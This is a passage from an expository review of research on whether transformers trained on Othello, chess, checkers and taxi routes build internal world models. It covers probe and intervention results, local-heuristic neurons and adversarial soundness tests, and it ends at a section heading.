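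These accuracies should be compared with a stricter baseline than guessing, because part of the board follows trivially from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a linear readout given only a record of who placed a disc where, with no discs turned over, reaches about 76% for black and white and 80% for mine and yours. Adding the network's activations didn't improve accuracy for black and white, but raised it by 18 percentage points for mine and yours. The 99.6% for mine and yours in the table is therefore strong evidence that the network tracks flips, while the 75% for black and white is no evidence of this.

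The model also seems to have only one linear record of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe classified squares with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions the probe used from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers.

### A worked example on one square

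Suppose a game starts with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, and Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has a single disc left, on E4, and three legal replies: C4, which traps D4; C6, which traps D5; and E6, which traps E5.

White is to move, so D5 is now "yours". The linear probe for D5 consists of three vectors of 512 numbers, w_mine, w_yours and w_empty. If x is the residual stream at the latest move, the probe gives each answer c a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

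s_c = w_c · x

p_c = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_mine) + exp(s_yours) + exp(s_empty)]

With invented scores of −3 for mine, 4 for yours and −2 for empty, the probability of "yours" is 0.997.

To turn D5 white inside the network, one adds the "mine" direction. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) writes this edit with the direction scaled to length one:

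x′ = x + α · w_mine / ‖w_mine‖

Each score then changes by α times the dot product of its vector with the scaled direction. If those products are 1 for "mine", −0.8 for "yours" and −0.2 for "empty", and α is 5, the new scores are 2, 0 and −3. The probe now classifies D5 as "mine" with a probability of 0.88.

So far this is only arithmetic on the probe. The test of the network is whether its predicted moves change to match the altered board, where White has discs on D5 and E4. No real game reaches this board, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. C6 should vanish from the predictions, because D5 is no longer a black disc that White can trap. B5, D3 and F5 should appear, because White could now trap C5, D4 or E5 against D5. C4 and E6 should stay. If the network's five most probable moves after the edit were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, the case would score two errors,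 one for including C6 and one for leaving out F5.

Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind at every layer, in 1,000 test cases. Flipping a disc gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with the older gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no edit. Because one vector addition did as well as repeated gradient steps, the original result is less likely to have come from the power of the editing method. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the same two edits on newer Othello networks and cautions that changing every layer steers most strongly but may alter more than it needs to.

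The edits are not perfect. In Nanda's first trials, on a handful of positions, legal moves normally had a log-probability of about −2, or 14%, and illegal ones about −11, or 0.002%. Moves that an edit made legal tended to end up with lower log-probabilities than the other legal moves, though even a rise from −11 to −4 would make a move about a thousand times more likely. Flipping two discs at once worked less reliably than flipping one.

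### How the network builds the record and when it uses it

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time for a whole game, as a programmer normally would. At every position in the list of moves, it has to work out the current board from all the earlier moves in a few steps.

Nanda and colleagues found parts of this process. Some attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. A probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention. The network also has directions for the discs that the latest move turned over. When the researchers subtracted the direction for one of these discs, the predicted moves shifted towards those legal with that disc unturned, and average errors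 on the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

In the second half of a game, the network often finds the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. With few empty squares left, nearly all of them may be legal, so a simpler computation could be enough. The network still uses its record of the board at this stage, since editing that record after move 30 gave 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without an edit. The record is apparently one of several ways the network finds legal moves.

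Small networks show more clearly that board information can be readable without affecting the moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks of different depths. The smallest had one layer and one attention head and still played legally about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered much of the board from the one-layer networks, but changing that information barely affected which moves the networks predicted. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the eight-layer one. Even in the eight-layer network, edits at the last two layers had no effect, although probes were most accurate there, probably because the network has finished using the board by that point.

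### Chess: pieces and players

Work on chess came first. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. They used the notation for moves to test the network, rather than probing its activations. The notation names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". When the network is given the first few moves of a game followed by "f1", a correct next token is a square that the piece on f1 can reach.

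In their example, both players have made three moves and White still has a bishop on f1. The legal answers for where it moves next are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the network had failed to track which piece was on f1, since bishops move only diagonally. An answer of g2 would suggest that it had failed to track the pawn there.

The researchers tested the network on 1,000 positions from well into unseen games. Given the piece that the player actually moved next, the network named a square it could legally move to 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, and 97.7% after 200,000. For other pieces that could legally move, the best figure was 91.9%. When the training games sometimes included the type of piece being moved, the researchers could also ask where a knight or bishop stood, and the network answered correctly at least 99.6% of the time.

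The network was worse at ranking every legal square above the illegal ones. Human games leave out many legal but pointless moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that a network trained only to predict the next token of strong games cannot distinguish an illegal move from a bad one.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, probed the activations of chess networks, partly because linear methods had worked badly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That result suggested that networks might form a clear record of the board only when trained on huge sets of random games. Karvonen trained networks of 25 and 50 million weights on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello data. The networks read each game as a string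 of single characters, so they also had to learn how characters combine into moves.

The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data. A chess square has 13 possible states, more than an Othello square, because it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Linear probes using the mine-and-yours coding from Othello identified these states with 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% on an untrained network.

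Karvonen intervened by picking a piece that the network was about to move and subtracting that piece's direction from the activations. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. The share of legal moves rose from 40.5% without the edit to 92.0% with it.

Much of this rise could come from the network no longer outputting moves for the missing piece. But the edit also led the network to make moves that were legal only because the piece was gone. Measured against the original board, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. After the edit, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the original board but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% of all moves were ones that the removal had made legal. A queen moving onto the deleted pawn's square would be one such move. The edit had side effects too,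 and in one example it made the record of the other pawns less distinct.

Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect how good the players are. Lichess records players' Elo ratings, but the network never received them. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050 using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. An estimate of skill helps predict moves because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position.

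Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. Adding the vector helped more in games that began with 20 random moves, where it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the network may have been predicting the bad moves weak players would make next. The improvement is better evidence than the decline, because almost any large disturbance can make a network play worse, but few would make it win more often.

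This extends the evidence slightly beyond the state of the board. The list of moves determines where every piece stands but only gives clues about who is playing. The chess network therefore linearly represents an uncertain fact about the source of its data, and this representation affects its output.

Checkers has been studied less. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained networks on 22,607 human games, and the eight-layer network produced legal sequences 99% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board with up to about 88% accuracy, well below the results for Othello and chess. The researchers did not try interventions, so nobody knows whether the network uses this information. Networks they trained on 16 million random games rarely produced a fully legal sequence, even though probes on them were about as accurate.

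### Seven language models trained on Othello

All of these networks were trained only on a game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) used designs from real language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest with seven billion weights. They trained two versions of each on Othello, one pretrained on text and one not. After training on the full set of nearly 24 million random games, every version chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their failure rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%.

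Pretraining on text mostly made learning slower. With 20,000 random games, the pretrained version made more illegal moves than the version without pretraining in six of the seven pairs. LLaMA-2's error rate was 41.5% with pretraining and 35.4% without. Mistral was the exception: its error rate was 30.6% with pretraining and 34.4% without.

To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard ran two of them on the same games and collected the vectors from their final layers, F₁ and F₂. They then looked for the matrix W that best maps one set onto the other:

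W* = argmin ‖W·F₁ − F₂‖

After applying the mapping, Yuan and Søgaard measured the cosine similarity between the two sets, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In one version, they fitted the mapping on vectors from the same moves in 1,000 games. In another, they matched the two sets without using information about which vectors belonged together. Scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across pairs of models. They conclude that the models learned similar features of the board and call this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

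The measure does not justify so strong a conclusion, because it compares models only with each other and never with the true board. Two models could match because both record which squares players have used, or how far the game has gone. A model also converts its final-layer vectors into predictions, so models trained to make the same predictions should have similar vectors there anyway. The scores come from models trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, yet some pairs of them reached similarities above 0.9, so high similarity evidently does not require an accurate representation of the board. The probes and edits on Othello-GPT are more direct evidence, because they test the content of individual squares.

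The experiment also provides little evidence about how a language model handles text. The similarity scores come only from versions without pretraining, which had never learned from ordinary text. The pretrained versions learned Othello from the same long lists of moves used to train a network starting from random weights. Their success shows that a language model's design can accommodate the game, but not that the pretrained models had been keeping a similar record of the situations in their training text. Pretraining also slowed learning, whereas one might have expected it to speed learning up if it had built a general method for tracking a changing situation.

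### What the experiments establish

In transformers trained on Othello and chess, researchers can decode the state of the game from the activations far better than from those of an untrained network. When they change that state in the activations, the predicted moves mostly change to fit. For checkers, they have shown only the decoding. The evidence is less favourable on whether the networks apply the rules consistently in every position.

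Nanda, whose results did much to strengthen the case, doubts that the details reveal much about large language models. One of his reasons is that a record of 64 squares, with two directions each, takes up to 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. The network has room for this because predicting legal moves is its only task. A language model has many other tasks, and for some of them a shortcut that uses fewer dimensions may work nearly as well as a full record of the situation. The experiments have found a state that researchers can read and use to steer the output, in networks that each learned a single game.

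## Do these networks follow the rules of the game or many local shortcuts?

Editing Othello-GPT's record of the board changes its predicted moves, but this does not show how the network works out the board or whether it applies the rules correctly in every position. It might use one general procedure that works for any line of discs, or many rules of thumb, each covering a few squares, that together are nearly always right. A linear probe could find the same accurate board in both cases. The difference would show up in unusual positions, where rules of thumb are more likely to fail.

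### Neurons with rules for a few squares

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme created by Nanda tried to find out which procedure Othello-GPT uses. According to Mitchell, they concluded that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each concern a small part of the board.

Their main example is a neuron in the second layer that becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which means belonging to the player who has just moved. This is often correct, because all three discs belong to that player if the move trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But the neuron's activation does not depend on who owns the discs. If the move trapped discs only along another line, B4 or C4 may still belong to the other player, and the neuron pushes the record the wrong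 way. Later layers then have to correct the error, so the network takes longer to reach the right colours. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs other neurons.

The students also found local rules in how the network chooses moves. The rule that a move must trap opposing discs gives 1,036 patterns when written out for every square, direction and length of line. In the second half of the network, the students found 610 neurons that each detected a set of patterns for a single move almost without error. These neurons are also local, but they are hardly shortcuts, because each one applies part of the real rule. The A4 neuron, by contrast, is sometimes wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

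*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated this search. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move, or the discs it flipped. A path through the tree that ends in high activity can be read as a rule, such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine", which describes one diagonal that makes a move to C1 legal. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

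To test whether the neurons do what their trees describe, the researchers chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons matching the first pattern, then compared positions where only the first pattern held with positions where only the second did. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell by 6.2 percentage points in the first group and 3.1 in the second. It dropped below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second.

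The neurons therefore contribute to the specific moves their trees describe, but in most positions other parts of the network kept the move fairly likely. For over half the neurons in that layer, no tree fit well. Some of these neurons may follow rules with more than four conditions, and others may belong to other mechanisms, such as circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. The students could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

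### Different histories of the same position

A network's output should depend on the rules and the current position, whatever happens inside it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ways to test this without probes. These tests apply to any deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which each move from a given state leads to exactly one next state. Othello and street maps are both examples.

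Vafa and colleagues first show why the usual measure, the share of predicted moves that are legal, can mislead. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of one in seven in every position predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full. Two different positions can allow the same next moves for a long time before their legal moves differ. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of a minimal automaton (one with no redundant states), some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. A proper test therefore has to look several moves ahead.

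Let L_W(q) be the set of continuations that the rules permit from state q. Let L_m(s) be the set that the model accepts after a sequence s, where accepting means giving every token a probability above some threshold, usually 1%. A model has recovered the rules completely if

L_m(s) = L_W(q) for every state q and every legal sequence s leading to q.

The *compression* test takes two sequences that reach the same state. It draws up to 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. If the model rejects any of them, the pair scores zero.

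The *distinction* test takes sequences s₁ and s₂ that reach different states, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. The model's recall is the share of these that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂:

recall = |B ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B|

Precision, conversely, starts with the shortest continuations by which the model separates the two sequences and measures what share of them are actually legal only from q₁.

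For their main example, Vafa and colleagues turned records of taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "east" and "north", each starting with an origin and a destination. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random walks. All three did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. For new pairs of places, the model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route 97% of the time.

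The stricter tests gave different results from the earlier ones, both for these models and for the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. A perfect model would score 1 on every test.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
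| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the test considered only the next turn, but 50% when it considered longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by this model's routes, adding a new street only when a route could not fit the real ones. This map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just occasional random errors added to a correct map.

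These faults mattered when the model could not follow its preferred route. The researchers occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. (Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the test as blocking 1% of the streets, but no street was closed for good.)

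The two Othello networks performed very differently on the same test. When random legal moves replaced 1% of its choices, the championship network completed 66% of games without breaking the rules. When they replaced 10%, it completed only 5%. The random-game network stayed at 97% or above. If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 45% of 60-move games will have at least one replacement. The championship network failed in 34% of games, so a single unexpected move was usually enough to make it break the rules later.

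Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network learns more of the underlying structure from random data than from real games. The Othello comparison cannot establish this by itself, because the random-game network had 20 million training games and the championship network had fewer than 140,000. The compression test may also be too strict for networks trained on human games. Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' skill from their moves. If two sequences reach the same board but suggest players of different strength, a good predictor should assign different probabilities to the next moves, and a legal but weak move may fall below the 1% threshold after only one of the sequences. This objection does not apply to the replacement test, which checks only whether the network's own moves are legal, and the championship network failed that test too.

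Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged the same further clue differently. This resembles the taxi result, but the comparison is loose because the researchers had to ask for verdicts in words, so an error could come from faulty reasoning as well as from a faulty record of the situation.

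### Legal play that forces illegal moves

A threshold for what a model accepts is always somewhat arbitrary. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity avoided using one by testing soundness, meaning that a model never predicts an illegal continuation of a legal sequence. A single counterexample disproves soundness. To find counterexamples in chess, they had an adversary play White, always legally, against a model that played its most probable move as Black.

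Researchers trained 24 chess networks with 86 million weights each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and the other three contained strong human games, games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. One method was ordinary next-token prediction, and another trained the network to give every legal option equal probability. The other two methods were the same, except that a linear board probe was trained together with the network. On unseen games, the networks made legal moves 94.65% to 99.98% of the time, depending on the network.

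The strongest adversary looked one move ahead. After a sequence s, it chose the legal move a that gave the highest value to

max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b

where M is the probability that the network gives to b. In other words, it played whatever move made the network's most likely illegal reply as likely as possible. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games against each network from ten-move openings in its training data. The network trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary tests, but the adversary forced an error in 97.2% of games. Roughly half of these errors were false announcements that the game had ended, which also break the rules.

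The corresponding Lichess network seemed much sounder, with errors in about 38% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were leading games back to familiar positions, because a network trained on human games gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves. They started its games with random legal moves that did not appear in its training data. The table shows how often it then broke the rules.

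| Start of the game | Opponent playing random legal moves | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from training games | 10.7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The rules of chess are the same in all these positions, so a network that had learned them in general form should not do so much worse in the later rows. Many networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in their training data, although how the pieces move doesn't depend on the length of the game.

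Even after 60 random moves, the Lichess network broke the rules less often than the network trained on random games did from familiar openings. So despite the results from Othello, random training games do not guarantee a sounder network in every game. Training on more games helped consistently, whatever their type.

If a network tries to move a piece from an empty square, or a piece belonging to its opponent, its record of the board is probably wrong. Two other kinds of error were among the most common in every network. One was moving a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it was blocked or could not stop a check. The other was breaking more complex rules, for instance by jumping over another piece. Both kinds could result from a wrong record of the board, or from an accurate record combined with incomplete rules.

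### Does the board found by a probe affect the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that the board found by their probes has no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. This seems to contradict the successful edits of board representations in Othello-GPT and in Karvonen's chess networks. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar report another success with chess in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They used linear probes to edit a transformer's board representation, and the edits worked 88% of the time, measured by the probability of legal moves. They also report that the residual stream depends on the current position consistently enough for the same edit to work at different points in a game.

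Several experiments provide evidence against a causal role for the board state that the probe reads. In one, an adversary chose the moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. It confused the probe but was less effective against the networks than might be expected. Against the Lichess network trained by next-token prediction, it forced errors in about 6% of games, fewer than an opponent who moved at random. In another experiment, training a network and a board probe together made the probe almost perfect on the larger datasets but hardly improved the network's soundness. For the network trained on ten million random games, the strongest adversary succeeded in 97.2% of games without the joint probe and 97.6% with it.

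Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the network's error and the probe's error. The gradient of an error is the direction in which changing the activations would increase that error fastest. If the network and the probe relied on the same information, one might expect the two gradients to point in similar directions. Across all 24 networks, the average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, so the gradients were almost at right angles.

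The layer explains much of the disagreement. Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes on the final layer, after the network had done nearly all its work. From there, only one linear step remains, in which the network gives each possible token a the score u_a · x, where x is the activation vector and u_a is a fixed vector for that token. If the correct token is b and p_a is the predicted probability of a, the gradient of the ordinary next-token error is

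g = Σ p_a u_a − u_b

The vector g is a combination of the output vectors u_a alone. If middle layers have already used the board to work out the moves, the old record of the board may remain in x along directions at right angles to every u_a. A probe could still read that record, and the probe's gradient would be at right angles to g, even though the network had relied on the record earlier. Other findings fit this explanation. In Othello, edits at the last two layers had no effect, although probes worked best there. Karvonen found that board probes on his chess networks were most accurate at layer 6 in the 8-layer network and layer 12 in the 16-layer one, whereas probes for the players' skill were most accurate at the final layer.

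How the pieces are labelled probably matters as well. Balogh and Jelasity labelled them as black or white, while the successful edits used "mine" and "yours". Their probes did much better with colours than the first linear probes on Othello-GPT, but on the Lichess network without joint training they were 97.0% accurate, or wrong on about two squares per board. Karvonen's best probe reached 99.6%, or about one wrong square in every four boards. A probe for colours may therefore pick up a less exact trace of the position than the record the network uses. Joint training does not solve this problem, because it can add a second record to the final layer for the probe to read while the network still chooses its moves in another way.

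Differences in training explain less, because Karvonen also used next-token prediction on the same collection of Lichess games. His networks were smaller and read moves one character at a time instead of square by square, but neither difference obviously explains why the board would lose its causal role.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The board that a probe reads in the final layer may have little influence on the next move even if an earlier record of the board strongly influences it. Editing the "mine" and "yours" directions in the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would test this directly, because their experiments looked for links between probe and prediction without changing the activations.

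Still, their experiments found that a network can break the rules even when a nearly correct board can be read from its activations. When the probe-confusing adversary forced illegal moves from the Lichess network, 81% of them were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the network had the information needed to reject those moves but did not apply it. With a jointly trained probe, the figure was 98%.

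### How often Othello-GPT breaks the rules

The random-game Othello-GPT did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests, but it makes some illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* sorted them into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping any opposing discs, and making a move that would have been legal only for the other player.

The researchers had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling each move in proportion to its predicted probability. In 885 of the games, every move was legal. The study also calculated the risk from the probabilities themselves. If p(t) is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move t, the chance of at least one illegal move by then is

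1 − [1 − p(1)] × [1 − p(2)] × … × [1 − p(t)]

This rose as the games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.13% per move. The 7.1% figure is lower than the 11.5% of games that contained an illegal move, because the calculation drops each game after its first illegal move and averages over the games that remain. Both are far above the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, but they had checked only the network's most probable move, while sampling sometimes picks an unlikely one.

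The activations also contain information about legality. The researchers took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the residual stream at that move, after the sixth layer. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was 78% accurate and did worst on moves to occupied squares, although that rule is the simplest to state. A detector that needed no labels relied on the activations' tendency to change less than usual after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time.

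It is less clear what the legality probes detect. The network was trained only on legal moves, so a probe might detect that an illegal move is out-of-distribution instead of finding a representation of the rule. The researchers did not edit the probe directions to see whether the network's predictions changed.

Their test of flipping is easier to interpret. They found 1,000 moves that turned over exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that left that disc alone. The board probe's odds that the disc belonged to one player rather than the other differed by a factor of about a million between the two moves. So Othello-GPT's record of the board follows this part of the rules closely, even if the network builds the record from many local rules.

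### Can a collection of local rules be a world model?

Readers of the students' analysis replied that a transformer of this size could hardly work any other way. Othello-GPT computes the finished board at each move only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next move have no access to it. The model therefore cannot update the board move by move and has to run many calculations at once.

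A short program also turns into local checks when a computer runs it. A program that finds legal moves might loop over every square and direction, checking one line of discs at a time. If all these checks ran side by side, they would look like many separate rules. By this argument, finding local rules in a network does not show that it lacks a general procedure. To decide that, one would have to check whether the rules cover every case and whether a short description could generate them all.

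The neurons that detect legal moves come fairly close to a correct general rule. In three of the later layers, the students found neurons for 75% of the 1,036 patterns under a strict standard for accuracy, and for 91% under a looser one. The A4 neuron fits less well, because any correct general rule would depend on who owns the discs. Approximate rules like this may be necessary to compute the board so quickly, but they also give the network more ways to be wrong.

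Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal and relevant to its task, but she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use for answering questions. She argues that if the bag-of-heuristics account is right, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles, than like a mechanical model of the solar system. Such a network would be tied to one version of Othello and could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. She suspects that people form more abstract models because their memory and processing speed are limited, while a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules.

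Othello-GPT is hard to test on the 10×10 board because it has no tokens for the extra squares. But abstraction can also be tested on the ordinary board, where a general rule would work equally well in familiar and unfamiliar positions. The championship Othello network and the Lichess chess network both fail this test badly. The random-game Othello-GPT nearly passes, although it is the version in which the students found the bag of heuristics. Local rules can evidently be reliable when they cover almost every position a network will encounter, and the 20 million random games exposed this network to an unusually wide range of positions.

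## Which properties of closed games make a board representation form?

Training on a wide range of games helps explain why the random-game Othello-GPT is so reliable, but Othello also differs from ordinary text in other ways. Its legal moves depend on a board that the move list never describes, the moves determine that board exactly, and a game lasts at most 60 moves. Researchers have trained small networks on data in which these properties differ, and the results suggest which properties affect whether a network forms a record of the hidden state.

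### Why a network records discs it does not need yet

In many Othello positions, the colour of a particular disc does not affect which moves are legal next. A network trained to predict the next move could ignore that colour for now, yet probes can usually read it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines where the training signal for such information comes from.

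Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the prediction error, which here means how the error responds to a small change in each weight. Rofin and colleagues pick the activations at one layer and one position i, and split the gradient into three parts. Let L_j be the error of the prediction made at position j, and let L_j* be the same error when the gradient may not pass through the chosen activations. The parts are

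direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i*

pre-cached = Σ (∇L_j − ∇L_j*), over all later positions j

shared = Σ ∇L_j*, over all positions j

and they add up to the full gradient. The direct part strengthens information that improves the very next prediction. The pre-cached part strengthens information that later positions can fetch through attention. The shared part exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that training builds for one point in the game also runs at all the others.

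The researchers trained a six-layer Othello network on 5.12 million random games. They counted a disc as useful if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. Probes read useful discs better than useless ones at every layer. The researchers then repeated the training run exactly and measured how far each part of the gradient pushed the network towards its final representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units.

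| Part of the gradient | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part made no detectable difference for discs that do not affect the next move. The network still learned these discs, mostly through shared weights and to a smaller extent because they would matter for later moves.

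Rofin and colleagues also trained a "myopic" Othello network, in which the error at one position could not adjust the computations at earlier positions. Attention still worked, but training did not encourage the network to prepare information for use at later positions. Its training was less stable, it never predicted moves as well as the ordinary network, and probes recovered much less of the board. They trained one network of each kind, so this comparison is only suggestive. A toy task with ten runs per condition gives firmer evidence. The network had to find which token most often followed "A" in a random list, which requires first marking the tokens that follow an "A" and then counting them. Ordinary networks were right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%.

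Ordinary text creates some of the same pressure to prepare for later words. On simple children's stories, small myopic models, which are trained without that pressure, had an average prediction error of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary models. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on both, so a model can learn simple syntax without pressure from later words. The representation of a word's position in the story depended more on pre-cached information, which the model computes early for later use. The researchers did not probe for story events, such as who was where, which would have been the closest match to a board.

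The researchers could not retrain a large model, so they used an approximation for Google's language model Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They removed one of these features at one token and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. The feature with the highest ratio of later to immediate effect responded to class and method definitions in computer code. This makes sense because a definition limits what can correctly follow many lines later, much as an early move does in Othello. In a story, by contrast, the colour of a coat may never matter again. Predicting later text therefore rewards a language model for tracking some details more than others, whereas almost any disc in Othello can affect a later move.

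### Information that training never puts to use

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) studied information that is present in a network's training but never needed for the task in question. The term comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and could later go straight to the food or water when they needed it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that transformers mostly lack this ability.

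In one experiment, a network learned many codebooks, each pairing 40 input tokens with output tokens. Some training documents listed the pairs, and others showed messages encoded with them. For certain codebooks, some pairs appeared only in the lists. The trained network could recite those lists, and it could encode a message using the list-only pairs if the list was in its input. Without the list, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those pairs.

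The same thing happened with relations between invented entities. The network learned 20,000 relations in one direction and all but 200 of them in reverse. It could reverse a relation given in its input, but could almost never reverse the 200 it had seen in only one direction during training. It did very well on these when its input included the relevant training document along with some irrelevant ones, but only if some training documents had shown a relation together with its reverse. Otherwise it scored about 12%.

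These failures contrast with the Othello result, in which a network learned about discs it did not need at the time. A disc that is irrelevant now often matters a few moves later in the same game, so millions of training games reward the network for representing its colour. No training example, however, required the unused pairs for encoding. A board representation that forms because it helps predict legal moves may therefore be of little use for questions that did not come up in training.

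Othello-GPT also has the easier task because it works out the board from moves in its current input, and the networks in these experiments handled information in their input well. A large model reading a story has a similar task. Combining facts scattered across its training documents is harder, although strong associations can help. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' datasets, where similar entities had similar attributes, even a network without retrieved documents did fairly well on reversed relations.

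### A state that the moves determine exactly

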